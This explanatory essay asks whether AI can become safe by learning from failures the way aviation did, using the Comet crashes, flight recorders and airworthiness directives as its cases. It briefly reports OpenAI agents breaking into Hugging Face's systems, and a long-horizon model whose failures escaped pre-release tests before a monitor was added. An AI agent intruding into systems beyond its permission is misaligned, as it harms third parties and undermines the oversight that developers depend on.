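# Safety learned from crashes in aviation and medicine as a template for AI

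## The argument that AI can be made safe the way flying was

Commercial aviation became very safe in large part because people studied its crashes. After a crash, investigators work out the cause, and manufacturers, airlines and regulators change the aircraft, the training or the rules to prevent the same failure from causing another. Anesthesia and nuclear power have similar practices. Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to become safe the same way, and at least one leading company, OpenAI, releases its systems partly on that principle.

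Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The early failures of a new technology do bounded damage: the harm stays limited in place and scale, so that people and institutions remain to learn from it.
2. Investigators find out what caused each failure.
3. The fix spreads to everyone who uses the technology, including operators who never had the accident.
4. The failure rate falls, and keeps falling as the cycle repeats.
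5. Advanced AI is a technology of this kind, so it can become safe in the same way.

The argument's claims about aviation can be checked against the historical record, but applying them to AI relies on an analogy. That analogy holds only as far as AI shares the features that made the cycle of learning from crashes work for aircraft.

An accident is an event that does serious harm. A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not, such as two aircraft passing far too close to each other. Exposure is the number of times a failure could have happened, counted in flights or passenger boardings for an airline and in operations for an anesthetist. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit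 of aims that its developers did not intend. It has no close counterpart in an aircraft, because an aircraft's parts have no aims.

### The airline record

Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has spent years refining the statistics of air safety, and he prefers to measure it by the risk of death per boarding. *World Airline Safety* (Barnett, 2019) explains this as the chance that the holder of a boarding pass picked at random from all those used in some period did not survive the flight.

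By that measure, flying has become much safer. Barnett and Jan Reig Torra published worldwide figures in the *Journal of Air Transport Management* in 2024. As ScienceAlert reported them, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings from 1968 to 1977, one for every 7.9 million from 2008 to 2017, and one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. The risk has roughly halved each decade since the late 1960s, which Barnett described to MIT News as "an aerial version of Moore's Law", a reference to the steady doubling of computing power on chips.

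Flying kept getting safer after the easy problems were solved, at least up to 2017. In an earlier paper, which MIT News also covered, Barnett found that the latest decade had brought an improvement closer to threefold than twofold. The United States improved even more. In the late 1990s its aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, set out to cut the passenger fatality rate by 80 percent by 2007. According to slides by Barnett (2019), the death risk on US airlines fell by 98 percent, from one in 2.2 million boardings in 1994–96 to one in 127.2 million in 2007–15.

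The same slides show that this safety varies widely between countries. In 2008–15, the risk per boarding was one in 20 million in the richest group of countries and one in a million in the least developed. Fixes do spread, but a passenger's risk still depends heavily on which country's airline they fly.

In the newest annual figures, the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026), the airlines' trade body, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, and 394 people on board died. That was worse than 2024, which had seven fatal accidents and 244 deaths, but single years mean little when the numbers are this small. Two crashes, of Air India flight 171 and PSA Airlines flight 5342, account for more than 77 percent of the 2025 deaths. Five-year averages are steadier, and they improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per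 5.6 million in 2021–2025. That is somewhat slower than Barnett's halving each decade, though IATA is counting fatal accidents and Barnett is counting deaths, and the two need not change at the same rate.

Most of the 51 accidents killed nobody. IATA's count includes events such as tail strikes, in which the rear of the aircraft scrapes the runway, if the damage is structural and the repair costs more than $1 million or a tenth of the aircraft's reserve value, whichever is lower. IATA has not raised that threshold for inflation since 2005, so milder events now qualify and the total understates the improvement.

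The failure rate fell a long way over several decades. It is harder to say how much of the fall came from investigating crashes, because engines, navigation and weather forecasting improved over the same period, and some of that improvement would have happened without any accident reports. The comparison also has a selection problem, because people who use aviation as the model for AI are choosing a technology that they already know turned out well.

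### Who makes the argument

Yann LeCun is the argument's most prominent defender. He is a professor at New York University, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award for his part in developing the neural networks behind current AI. Fortune (2023) reported him saying that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. He said engineers eventually made turbojets "incredibly reliable and safe". He added that an advanced AI would run in a data center with an off switch, and that if its developers realize it is not safe, "you just don't build it".

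LeCun went into more detail in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his time at Meta. He rejected a scenario, which he attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, in which someone turns on a slightly flawed superintelligent system and it immediately takes over the world. He compared this to imagining that in 1960 someone would build the first transatlantic jet, skip the test flights, put a thousand people in it and hope that it did not blow up. Real airliners took "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". TIME's editors added a note to his answer saying that thousands of passengers had died during this trial and error. Those deaths are consistent with LeCun's argument, which allows for limited damage, but they show how many people can die before a technology "eventually" becomes safe.

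Much of LeCun's confidence comes from two other beliefs, one about timing and one about design, and someone could accept the history of the turbojet while rejecting both. On timing, he told TIME that nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system yet, that large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) are an "off-ramp" from the highway towards truly intelligent machines, and that current systems pose no existential risk. If he is right, today's failures come from weak machines, and there is plenty of time to learn from them. On design, he proposes to hard-wire a system's objectives and guardrails so that it cannot produce an output that breaks them. This fits the turbojet comparison a little awkwardly, because a machine that is safe by construction does not have to crash first. LeCun is therefore relying partly on engineering that he expects to work in advance, and only partly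 on trial and error.

LeCun did not change his mind after July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, he said that OpenAI had run the agents in environments it had not properly isolated, that they had done what their designers built them to do, and that better security could have prevented the breach. If he is right, the breach fits the aviation pattern well, because people made a mistake that someone can identify and the next team can avoid.

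OpenAI reaches a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite forecast. LeCun thinks that language models lead nowhere near human-level intelligence, while OpenAI sees its models as steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The company used to think of AGI as a sudden moment when its systems would go from toy problems to changing the world. It now regards the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, according to a passage from its *How we think about safety and alignment* that Zvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI concludes in the same document that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is "to learn from the current system". It calls this iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps and correcting them based on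 what goes wrong in use.

The policy depends on each model being only slightly more capable than the last, so that one model's failures are a fair guide to the next one's. After a large jump in ability, they would no longer be a fair guide. OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, over fears of malicious use, and it now describes that caution as fitting a view it has since given up, that AI advances in sudden jumps.

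OpenAI opened its models to outside developers in June 2020. Looking back on the first two years, it wrote that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. People often misused the models in ways other than those the company had feared most.

The most detailed example comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026), which describes a model that the company had trained to work on a task for a long time and released to a limited group of its own staff. The model failed in ways that the pre-release tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. Its engineers then built new tests from these failures. They found, among other things, that models became worse at remembering their instructions over long runs, and they trained the model to do better. They also added a monitor that reads the whole course of a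 session instead of one action at a time and can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI reports that improving on the new tests led to safer behavior in actual use. The company restored limited access and concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

This is the aviation cycle on a small scale, and it is a fair point in the argument's favor. But the account comes from OpenAI, which ran the system, investigated the failures, chose the fixes and judged the results. The tests missed the failures, which supports the claim that some problems only show up in use, but also means that passing the tests was poor evidence that the model was safe to use. LeCun's jet, by contrast, is test-flown before it carries passengers.

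Other versions of the argument rely more on regulation. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* groups AI with railroads, cars, aviation and nuclear energy. According to the essay, the approaches that worked best combined clear government standards with procedures that kept businesses' costs down. On this view, safety comes from standards and approval as much as from engineers' own corrections, but the expectation that AI will follow the older technologies is the same.

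### What the cycle needs in order to work

Several advantages made it possible to learn from aviation crashes, and a technology without them may not improve in the same way. The seven most important were that failures were survivable, their causes could be identified, designs stayed stable, planes flew enough to reveal problems, no opponent was adapting, people had incentives to fix problems, and reports were shared.

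A failure is survivable in this sense if the damage is limited. A plane crash can kill everyone on board, but the airline, the manufacturer, the regulator and the traveling public remain. Critics of the argument deny that this holds for advanced AI, where the first serious failure might be impossible to recover from.

Next, investigators have to be able to identify the cause of a failure, because a wrong diagnosis leads to a useless repair. In aviation, they can reconstruct a flight from wreckage and recordings. LeCun's account of the Hugging Face breach shows why the diagnosis matters. Better isolation is enough if poor isolation was the whole cause, but it would not correct any misalignment that contributed.

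A diagnosis has lasting value only if the design is stable. An airline can fix a faulty part across its fleet because the aircraft are alike, and ten years of safe service are evidence about the eleventh only if the aircraft has not changed much. OpenAI's "continuous world" is a weaker version of the same condition, in which models change, but supposedly in steps small enough that earlier lessons still apply.

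How quickly an industry can learn from accidents depends on how much it operates. Airlines averaged 34.5 million flights a year in 2021–2025, with one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, which gave investigators about six fatal accidents to study each year. An industry a thousandth the size, with the same accident rate, would have one about every 160 years. Near misses provide more cases to study, if people report them.

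It is easy to overlook that aviation safety has mostly not had to deal with an opponent who adapts. Metal fatigue does not change when engineers strengthen a wing, but people change their methods in response to defences. Interference with satellite navigation is a current example. Reports of spoofing, in which someone transmits false signals that can mislead an aircraft about its position, rose by 193 percent between 2023 and 2025 according to IATA, while the long-run accident record was still improving.

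Investigators can recommend a fix, but a manufacturer or an airline has to pay for it, and will do so more readily if crashes frighten customers away or a regulator can ground the fleet. LeCun assumes that AI developers face similar incentives when he says they will not build an unsafe system. But a company that expects a rival to build the system anyway has a reason to go ahead.

Finally, shared reporting is how a lesson gets from one operator to all the others. In aviation, a treaty called the Chicago Convention makes the state where an accident happens responsible for investigating it, and sets out what that state must report to the rest of the world. But by IATA's count, states completed only 63 percent of the reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 in line with their obligations. The share was 81 percent in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and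 19 percent in Africa, which also had the highest accident rate of any region in 2025.

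## The Comet crashes and the flight recorder

Two Comet airliners broke up over the Mediterranean in 1954. There were no survivors or distress calls, and investigators had very little wreckage at first. They found the cause, but the airline had resumed Comet flights before they did.

In May 1952, the de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to enter scheduled passenger service. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so its cabin had to withstand a much greater difference between inside and outside pressure. The cabin stretched during each climb and relaxed during each descent. Many such cycles can cause fatigue, in which metal cracks under a load it would easily bear once.

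De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin at twice its working pressure, although the rules required only one and a third times, according to Lord Cohen, the judge who conducted the inquiry, in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). The company and the British regulator, the Air Registration Board, believed that a cabin that survived this test would not fail from fatigue in service. By 1953 engineers had begun to worry about fatigue in pressurized cabins, so de Havilland pressurized the same test section about 16,000 more times. The metal cracked at the corner of a window after about 18,000 cycles in all. A Comet was meant to make about 10,000 flights in its working life, so the margin looked ample.

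### Flying again without a cause

On January 10, 1954, a Comet known from its registration as Yoke Peter left Rome for London. About twenty minutes later, as it climbed towards 27,000 feet, its crew's radio message to another aircraft stopped mid-sentence. The plane fell into the sea off Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, the British Overseas Airways Corporation, suspended its Comet services.

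A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator then listed possible causes of the crash, including vibrating control surfaces, gusts, fatigue in the wing, a burst window and an engine fire. They thought fire was the most likely cause, but had the fleet modified against the other dangers too. They did not seriously suspect fatigue in the cabin, because of the 18,000 cycles. The regulator's chairman told the minister that the changes were meant "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". A separate advisory board acknowledged that nobody had found the cause, but saw no reason to restrict the aircraft. Comets began carrying passengers again on March 23, while the Royal Navy was still searching for wreckage.

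Sixteen days later a second Comet, Yoke Yoke, broke up near Naples while climbing out of Rome, killing 21 people. The airline immediately stopped all Comet flights, and the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

The committee had been careful and its modifications were sensible, but they addressed only the causes it had considered, and it had ruled out the real one because of a test that everybody trusted. Investigators turned to cabin fatigue only after the second crash, largely because the two crashes were so alike and the modifications had made many other explanations unlikely.

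### The tank and the sea bed

Sir Arnold Hall ran the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, the government's aeronautical laboratory. On April 18 he decided to put a complete Comet cabin through repeated simulated flights. His engineers pressurized the cabin with water because a cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence of where the break began. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin full of it fails fairly gently, and engineers can find the origin, repair the damage and test again. They enclosed the fuselage in a tank, filled both together so that the weight of the water would not distort the structure, and pumped extra water into the cabin for each simulated flight. They also bent the wings up and down to imitate gusts.

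The aircraft in the tank, Yoke Uncle, had already made 1,230 pressurized flights. It lasted another 1,830 in the tank, for a total of 3,060, before the cabin split open from the corner of a window. Algae in the water had stained part of the crack, so it must have been there for several cycles before the cabin split. The engineers then attached strain gauges and estimated the stress at the corner at more than 40,000 pounds per square inch, well over half of what the metal could bear in a single loading. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over two or three inches, and fatigue starts where the stress is highest.

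The specimen in the earlier test had lasted about six times as long because de Havilland had first put it through a strength test at double pressure. This had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners by a tiny amount, which eased the stress there in every later cycle and made the specimen more resistant to fatigue. Cohen accepted this as at least part of the explanation. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a later account by the US regulator, the FAA, treats it as the main one. In 1956 British rules began to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests.

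Yoke Uncle showed that a Comet cabin could fail early, but not that Yoke Peter's had, and three aircraft were too few to settle the question from flight counts. Yoke Peter had made 1,290 pressurized flights and Yoke Yoke only 900. W. Tye, the regulator's chief technical officer, thought it improbable that both would fail so soon if a typical cabin lasted 3,000 flights. P. B. Walker of Farnborough answered that the lives of supposedly identical structures under high stress can differ by a factor of nine, and the lives of these three cabins differed by a factor of just over three.

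The wreckage was much more useful. The Navy searched the sea floor off Elba with television cameras, the first time anyone had used them for this, and by the end of August it had recovered about 70 percent of the aircraft. Farnborough's engineers pieced the fuselage back together. They also built wooden scale models designed to break where they suspected the Comet had, launched them from a balloon, and photographed the falling pieces. The pieces came down much as the wreckage suggested Yoke Peter's had.

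The engineers reasoned that if the cabin had burst, some parts would have fallen earlier along the flight path, closer to Rome, so they had boats trawl there. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof containing two small windows that covered radio aerials. Specialists found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole by the corner of the rear window, and the fractures ran outwards from that area. Scrapes of cabin paint on the wings showed that the wings were still attached when the cabin burst. De Havilland's engine company swung a running engine like a pendulum until its turbine broke in the same way as Yoke Peter's, which indicated that the engine damage was a result of the break-up and not its cause.

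Tye admitted that he could not name a cause that the investigators at Farnborough had overlooked, and Cohen concluded that metal fatigue had burst the cabin. Cohen blamed nobody, because de Havilland had followed what engineers then regarded as good practice.

### A witness in the cockpit

The unexplained Comet crashes also led to the flight recorder. In 1953, after a Comet had broken up in a storm near Calcutta, Australian officials called experts to a meeting in Melbourne to discuss what might be wrong with the aircraft. One of them was David Warren, a fuel chemist at the government's Aeronautical Research Laboratories. As he later told the historian Jeremy Sear (2001), in *The ARL ‘Black Box’ Flight Recorder*, his mind wandered to a pocket dictation machine he had seen at a trade exhibition, which recorded sound on steel wire. If one had been running in the cockpit, investigators could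 have pulled the wire out of the wreckage and listened to it.

Warren put the idea in a memorandum in April 1954. He proposed a closed loop of wire that passed an erasing head and then a recording head every two minutes, so that it always held the last two minutes of conversation. A crash would switch the recorder off and preserve that conversation. He also meant the short loop to reassure pilots who might object to being overheard, since the recorder would have erased everything said in flight by the time the aircraft had taxied in. In 1955 he suggested adding instrument readings, coded as dots at pitches outside the range of the human voice. His prototype held four hours of sound and took eight instrument readings four times a second, according to the National Museum of Australia's *black box invented*.

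Hardly anyone wanted David Warren's flight recorder at first. Pilots feared that their employers would use it to spy on them, Australia had few air crashes, and a Commonwealth research council decided in 1955 to take no action. John Bibo, an airline engineer on the council, remembered it as "a solution looking for a problem". The idea gained support only after a British official saw the device on a visit in 1958 and invited Warren to London. In Australia, support came after an airliner crashed at Mackay in Queensland in 1960 and the inquiry's judge strongly recommended recorders, according to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *David Warren*. Australia then became the first country to make cockpit voice recording compulsory. Sear dates the requirement to 1963, and the National Museum to 1967.

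Today's airliners record both flight data and cockpit sound. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as height, speed and the positions of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores what the pilots say to each other and to air traffic controllers, along with alarms and other sounds. Investigators synchronize the two recordings to compare what the aircraft was doing with what the crew thought it was doing.

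Bibo's objection was stronger than it sounds, because he and his colleagues were worried about metal fatigue, which a voice recorder would not have found. Warren himself expected a recording of a sudden explosion to capture only the start of the bang. On Yoke Peter, recorders could have shown a normal flight up to the last instant and a crew with no warning. That would have ruled out pilot error and several of the committee's other suspected causes, but investigators would still have had to find the bolt hole. When a crew misreads an instrument in a sound aircraft, however, the wreckage may show nothing wrong, and the recording may be nearly the only evidence.

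### Accidents that existing knowledge could not foresee

In April 1988, an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore off Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant died and 65 people were injured. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that salt water had seeped between the bonded metal sheets of the fuselage, corroding them and forcing them apart. This put extra stress on the rivets, and fatigue cracks grew until the structure failed.

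John Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) examines why the tear did not stop. Boeing had designed the fuselage to withstand cracks in its skin. Straps divided it into ten-inch squares and were supposed to turn a spreading crack aside, so that a single panel would flap open and let the air out harmlessly. Boeing had even allowed for a 40-inch crack. Its engineers had good grounds for trusting the design, but they were wrong. Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a well-reasoned engineering belief that turns out to be false.

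Downer contrasts the epistemic accident, which results from a false belief, with sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accident", in which several trivial faults happen to combine in a way that nobody could have predicted. Such a coincidence is unlikely to recur, and engineers learn little from it. A false belief affects every aircraft that relies on it, so the accident is likely to happen again until somebody corrects the belief, and the correction is useful well beyond the one aircraft. Downer expects more epistemic accidents in highly innovative systems, which helps explain why he considers it important for designs to change slowly.

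The Comet fits this description very well. It was a radically new aircraft, its maker and regulator shared a mistaken belief, and two were lost within three months. The Aloha accident fits less well. The airline industry already knew that some early 737 fuselages were prone to cracking and relied on inspections to catch the cracks, and the NTSB faulted the airline's maintenance. Aloha replied that it had complied with every relevant federal order. Downer gives the NTSB's criticism little weight because US accident reports conventionally assign blame. Still, better inspections might have saved the aircraft even though the design of its skin relied on a false belief.

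Even if some accidents are unforeseeable, the Comet inquiry does not show that a new technology must have them to become safe. British officials had drafted a requirement for repeated pressure tests on military transports in October 1952, and the civil regulator proposed its own in June 1953, so people were considering the danger of repeated pressurization well before the Elba crash. R. H. T. Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the inquiry he was aware that the earlier overload might have lengthened the test specimen's life, but thought the margin was large enough to allow for this. An unused cabin tested in a tank in 1953 would very probably have cracked early, with nobody on board.

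Engineers needed to see a Comet cabin fail, but the failure could have happened on the ground. The crashes mainly gave people a reason to look for it. Before Elba, sacrificing an airliner to check a test that had already gone well would have seemed extravagant. Downer is right that testing leaves a gap, because a test reveals only the failures that its conditions can produce, and engineers choose those conditions using the same beliefs that may be wrong. The gap is likely to be wide in a very new technology, where those beliefs have been tried little in practice.

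### Cars that need not keep a record

Airliners carry recorders because governments require them. The United States has no such rule for partly automated cars. In early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, ran into stationary vehicles on highways and killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered away. The NTSB concluded that the drivers had relied too much on the automation. One had probably been distracted by the navigation system, and the other was drunk and using a phone.

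Investigators knew that BlueCruise was on in the San Antonio crash because the NTSB obtained data from the vehicle, though no federal rule had required the car to record any. In its final report, dated March 31, the NTSB (2026) listed the lack of such a rule among the safety problems it had found, along with manufacturers' poor awareness of crashes involving their own systems. CNN's Alexandra Skores, in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reported that without recorded data manufacturers often cannot properly report these crashes. The road-safety regulator has ordered them to report certain crashes, but a company cannot report a crash it does not know about, and damage to a car does not show whether the driver or the software was in control. A low count of reported crashes may therefore mean that the system is safe or that crashes went unreported.

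The NTSB recommended that cars record crash data and notify the manufacturer automatically. Ford responded that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise and that it would consider the recommendations seriously.

### Record, remains and reproduction

To explain a failure with confidence, investigators need a record of what happened, the remains of whatever failed, and a test that makes it fail again in the same way. For an AI agent, the record is a log of its actions and any reasoning it wrote down. Investigators read these records after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The remains are the exact version of the model, its instructions and the software it could access. The test is to run that model again under the same conditions, enough times to see how often it does the same thing.

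AI developers have a large advantage over Farnborough, because a model can survive an accident undamaged and they can copy it as often as they like. But they can also repeat de Havilland's mistake. If a company has retrained the model since the failure, or reruns it in a simplified setting, a reassuring result may be as poor a guide to the model that failed as 18,000 cycles on an overstretched cabin were to the Comets in service.

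Investigators should also be less confident in their verdict when evidence is missing, as the court was in 1955. The sea near Naples was about 3,300 feet deep, and searchers recovered almost nothing of Yoke Yoke. The tank test applied to it as much as to Yoke Peter, and the circumstances of the two crashes were nearly the same. Yet the minister told Parliament the court could call it only "at least possible" that Yoke Yoke's crash had the same cause (Hansard, 1955).

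## Fleet-wide fixes and stable aircraft designs

After investigators find out why one aircraft failed, mechanics must check or repair the others like it before the finding protects anyone. Aviation regulators can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires airlines to inspect or fix every aircraft of a given type.

### How a regulator orders a repair

In the United States, accident investigators cannot issue such an order. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) explains that the agency had made 15,682 safety recommendations by September 2025 but has no power to regulate. That power belongs to the FAA, which often acts on problems that have never caused an accident. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, a manufacturer must report any failure, malfunction or defect it learns of in its products and design the correction.

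FAA engineers then judge how dangerous the problem is, following the steps in the agency's internal order *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023). They make a preliminary risk assessment, do a fuller analysis, and take the case to a review board. If the danger looks urgent, they can start corrective action before the fuller analysis. The formal search for a cause begins only after the board has met, so officials can ground an aircraft before they know why it failed. In 1954, by contrast, British officials let the Comet fly again without knowing why it had crashed.

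The federal rule in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002) requires the FAA to find, before issuing a directive, that a product has an unsafe condition and that the condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. An airline that ignores the directive breaks the law each time it flies the aircraft. It may use a different remedy if the FAA approves. Airlines must keep records of how they complied, and the FAA can use its inspectors' data to track how quickly they do the work.

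The FAA usually publishes a proposal and takes public comments before it makes a directive final, which can be slow. In August 2026 it ordered inspections of 471 Boeing 737 MAX jets for cracks in a metal sheet that reinforces the fuselage around doorways. Nobody had found such a crack in a MAX, but airlines had found them in the previous generation of 737s, and the FAA reasoned that Boeing designed and built the two in similar ways. *FAA orders crack inspections for hundreds of Boeing 737 Max jets* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Boeing sent instructions for inspecting the older aircraft in 2019 and that the FAA made those inspections compulsory in 2021. The FAA's order for the MAX came about seven years after Boeing's instructions for the older model, although Boeing had already extended the inspections to the MAX voluntarily.

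When the danger is imminent, the FAA can skip the proposal and send an emergency directive to the registered owners. It takes effect at once, and the public can comment afterwards.

### Six thousand Airbuses in three days

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched nose-down without being commanded to. It descended for several seconds before the autopilot corrected the descent, according to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*. The aircraft landed safely.

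Airbus suspected the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. Scramble reported that Airbus had found a weakness in the flight controls that appeared during strong solar radiation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which oversees Airbus designs, warned that in the worst case the computer could move the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, so sharply that the aircraft's structure would fail.

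On November 28, Airbus alerted airlines and EASA issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), which took effect at 23:59 UTC the next day. After that, an airline had to replace or modify the suspect computer before the aircraft's next flight. The only exception was for up to three flights without passengers, to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

The FAA issued a matching order the same day. In the order's formal publication, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the agency estimated that the order covered 2,007 US aircraft. About 550 of them might need the repair, at three hours of labor each.

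The repair was quick because most of the affected aircraft only needed a recent software update undone, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. On December 1, Airbus (2025) announced that fewer than 100 of the around 6,000 potentially affected aircraft worldwide still awaited modification. Kamel (2025), in *Airbus says most of its 6,000 A320 jets modified after software issue*, called this the largest emergency recall in Airbus's history.

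Airbus and the regulators took 29 days to go from the JetBlue flight to the order, and the airlines took three days to finish nearly all the work. They did so before the cause was settled. In July 2026, EASA replaced the emergency order with a longer-lasting one, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which still described the computer as a "possible contributing factor", based on a preliminary assessment by Airbus. Acting on a suspicion was reasonable here, because the earlier software had already flown and going back to it had few drawbacks.

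The same episode shows a danger in large fleets of identical machines. One software update had given thousands of aircraft the same weakness. Engineers call this a correlated failure, because many units can fail for one shared reason and so can't be treated as independent trials.

### The MD-11's six months on the ground

Five days after the JetBlue descent, on November 4, 2025, the left engine of a UPS cargo plane came off during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three crew members and at least 11 people on the ground. The plane was an MD-11, which McDonnell Douglas designed before Boeing bought the company. The FAA grounded every MD-11 within days, according to TAG24's *Cargo plane involved in fatal Louisville crash cleared for return to flight*.

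Investigators quickly found fatigue cracks in the structure that attaches the engine to the wing, and published a preliminary report on November 20. They later traced the cracking to a bearing in the rear engine mount. Unlike Airbus, Boeing had no recent change to reverse, so it had to work out a repair and have the FAA approve it. FedEx, the largest remaining operator, helped Boeing develop a new part, Kulisch reported in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*. FedEx had to ship the engine mounts of parked aircraft to its maintenance hubs, and its pilots had to take a refresher course.

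FedEx flew two MD-11s commercially on May 10, 2026, after a six-month grounding. On May 11, the FAA confirmed that it had approved Boeing's procedure for returning the aircraft to service, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB News Updates*. FedEx had warned that the grounding could cost the company up to $175 million, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*. UPS retired its whole MD-11 fleet during the grounding.

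The NTSB was still investigating when MD-11 flights resumed, and it held a hearing on the crash the following week. The Comet had also returned to service before a final verdict, but the MD-11 returned with a replacement for a part that investigators had found cracked. Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator for the NTSB and the FAA, was surprised that it had taken so long.

The worst delay came before the accident. By 2011, Boeing knew of four earlier failures of the part, on three different aircraft, and had concluded that they did not make flight unsafe, according to WTOP News' *The MD-11 cargo planes like the one in last fall's deadly UPS* (2026). Boeing had the evidence from service but misjudged it. A binding order does not guarantee safety either. The FAA issued one after the first of two 737 MAX crashes, but it did not prevent the second.

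### Why jetliners are more reliable than tests can show

Every directive relies on aircraft being similar enough for one to be a good guide to another. John Downer, whose idea of epistemic accidents helps explain the Comet crashes, thinks this similarity is also the main reason anyone can know that a new airliner is safe. *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) begins with the FAA's requirement that each safety-critical system on a new airliner average more than a billion flight hours before failing. Engineers cannot demonstrate this directly, because the test would take over 114,000 years.

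When a system's failure rate is too low to establish by testing, engineers test its components, which is manageable, and calculate the system's rate from the results. Suppose a component has a probability *p* of failing during some period, and an identical component can take over from it. If the two fail independently, the probability that both fail is *p* × *p*. If *p* is one in 10,000, both fail in an average of one in 100 million such periods.

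Multiplying failure probabilities gives the wrong answer if the failures are connected. An airliner can fly after losing an engine, but a flock of birds may hit both engines, and one exploding engine may destroy the aircraft. Tests of single components can also mislead engineers if the conditions are not realistic enough, as de Havilland's cabin test did. To test whether an engine can withstand birds, engineers run it at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, and experts still dispute which species to use, how many, and at what speed. Errors of this size hardly matter for most machines, but they matter a great deal for a claim about reliability over a billion hours.

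Downer finds that reliability forecasts have usually been accurate for the airliners that have flown enough to check them against the record. His "aviation paradox" is that, by the reasoning above, such forecasts should often be wrong.

Downer's explanation is that regulators really depend on how earlier aircraft performed, rather than on the tests and calculations. They check that the proposed changes will do no harm and assume that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old ones. He describes the process as "actuarial more than it is predictive", like setting insurance premiums from past claims. It works because the industry changes its designs little and slowly, a practice he calls design stability. For example, manufacturers wanted the fuel savings from electronic flight controls and composite materials but waited until air forces had used both for decades.

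To predict an airliner's reliability, engineers need a similar earlier aircraft and a long service record. To improve it, they also need investigators who learn from failures, and much of what investigators learn is very specific, such as how metal fatigues around a certain arrangement of rivets in salty air. A new design can make that knowledge worthless, but each repair adds to earlier ones if the design stays much the same.

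Downer's account fits the crack inspections on the 737 MAX very well. The A320 recall is harder to explain this way, because a small change to a familiar aircraft caused the problem. Downer accepts that modest changes can have fatal effects and claims only that they are much easier to manage than an unproven design. The recall supports that claim, since the familiar version was still available.

### Concorde and nuclear reactors

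If long experience with one design makes airliners safe, a radically different airliner should be less safe, even when equally skilled people build it and the same kind of regulator approves it. Downer's example is Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 at more than twice the speed of other airliners. It needed a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys, unusual landing gear and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. Its engines shared housings, which regulations forbid on other jetliners. Downer lists the shared housings among the factors in the crash near Paris in July 2000.

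That was Concorde's only serious accident in 27 years, but only 14 of the aircraft entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in all. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners.

However, one crash is weak evidence of a crash rate. An airliner that crashed once per million flights on average would have about a 5 percent chance of crashing at least once in 50,000 flights. Concorde was therefore probably more dangerous than its conventional rivals, but nobody can say by how much. This uncertainty also supports Downer's argument, because even 27 years of service gave regulators too few flights to check their forecast.

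Nuclear reactors have the same problem on a larger scale. About 400 were operating in 2011. Downer calculates that even if all of them had run without an accident since the beginning of the nuclear age, their combined hours would be only about a tenth of what is needed to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. Reactors also differ from one another far more than airliners do. Some use pressurized water, and others use boiling water, gas or molten salt. Each type has changed greatly over the years, and builders adapt individual plants to local earthquake and flood risks.

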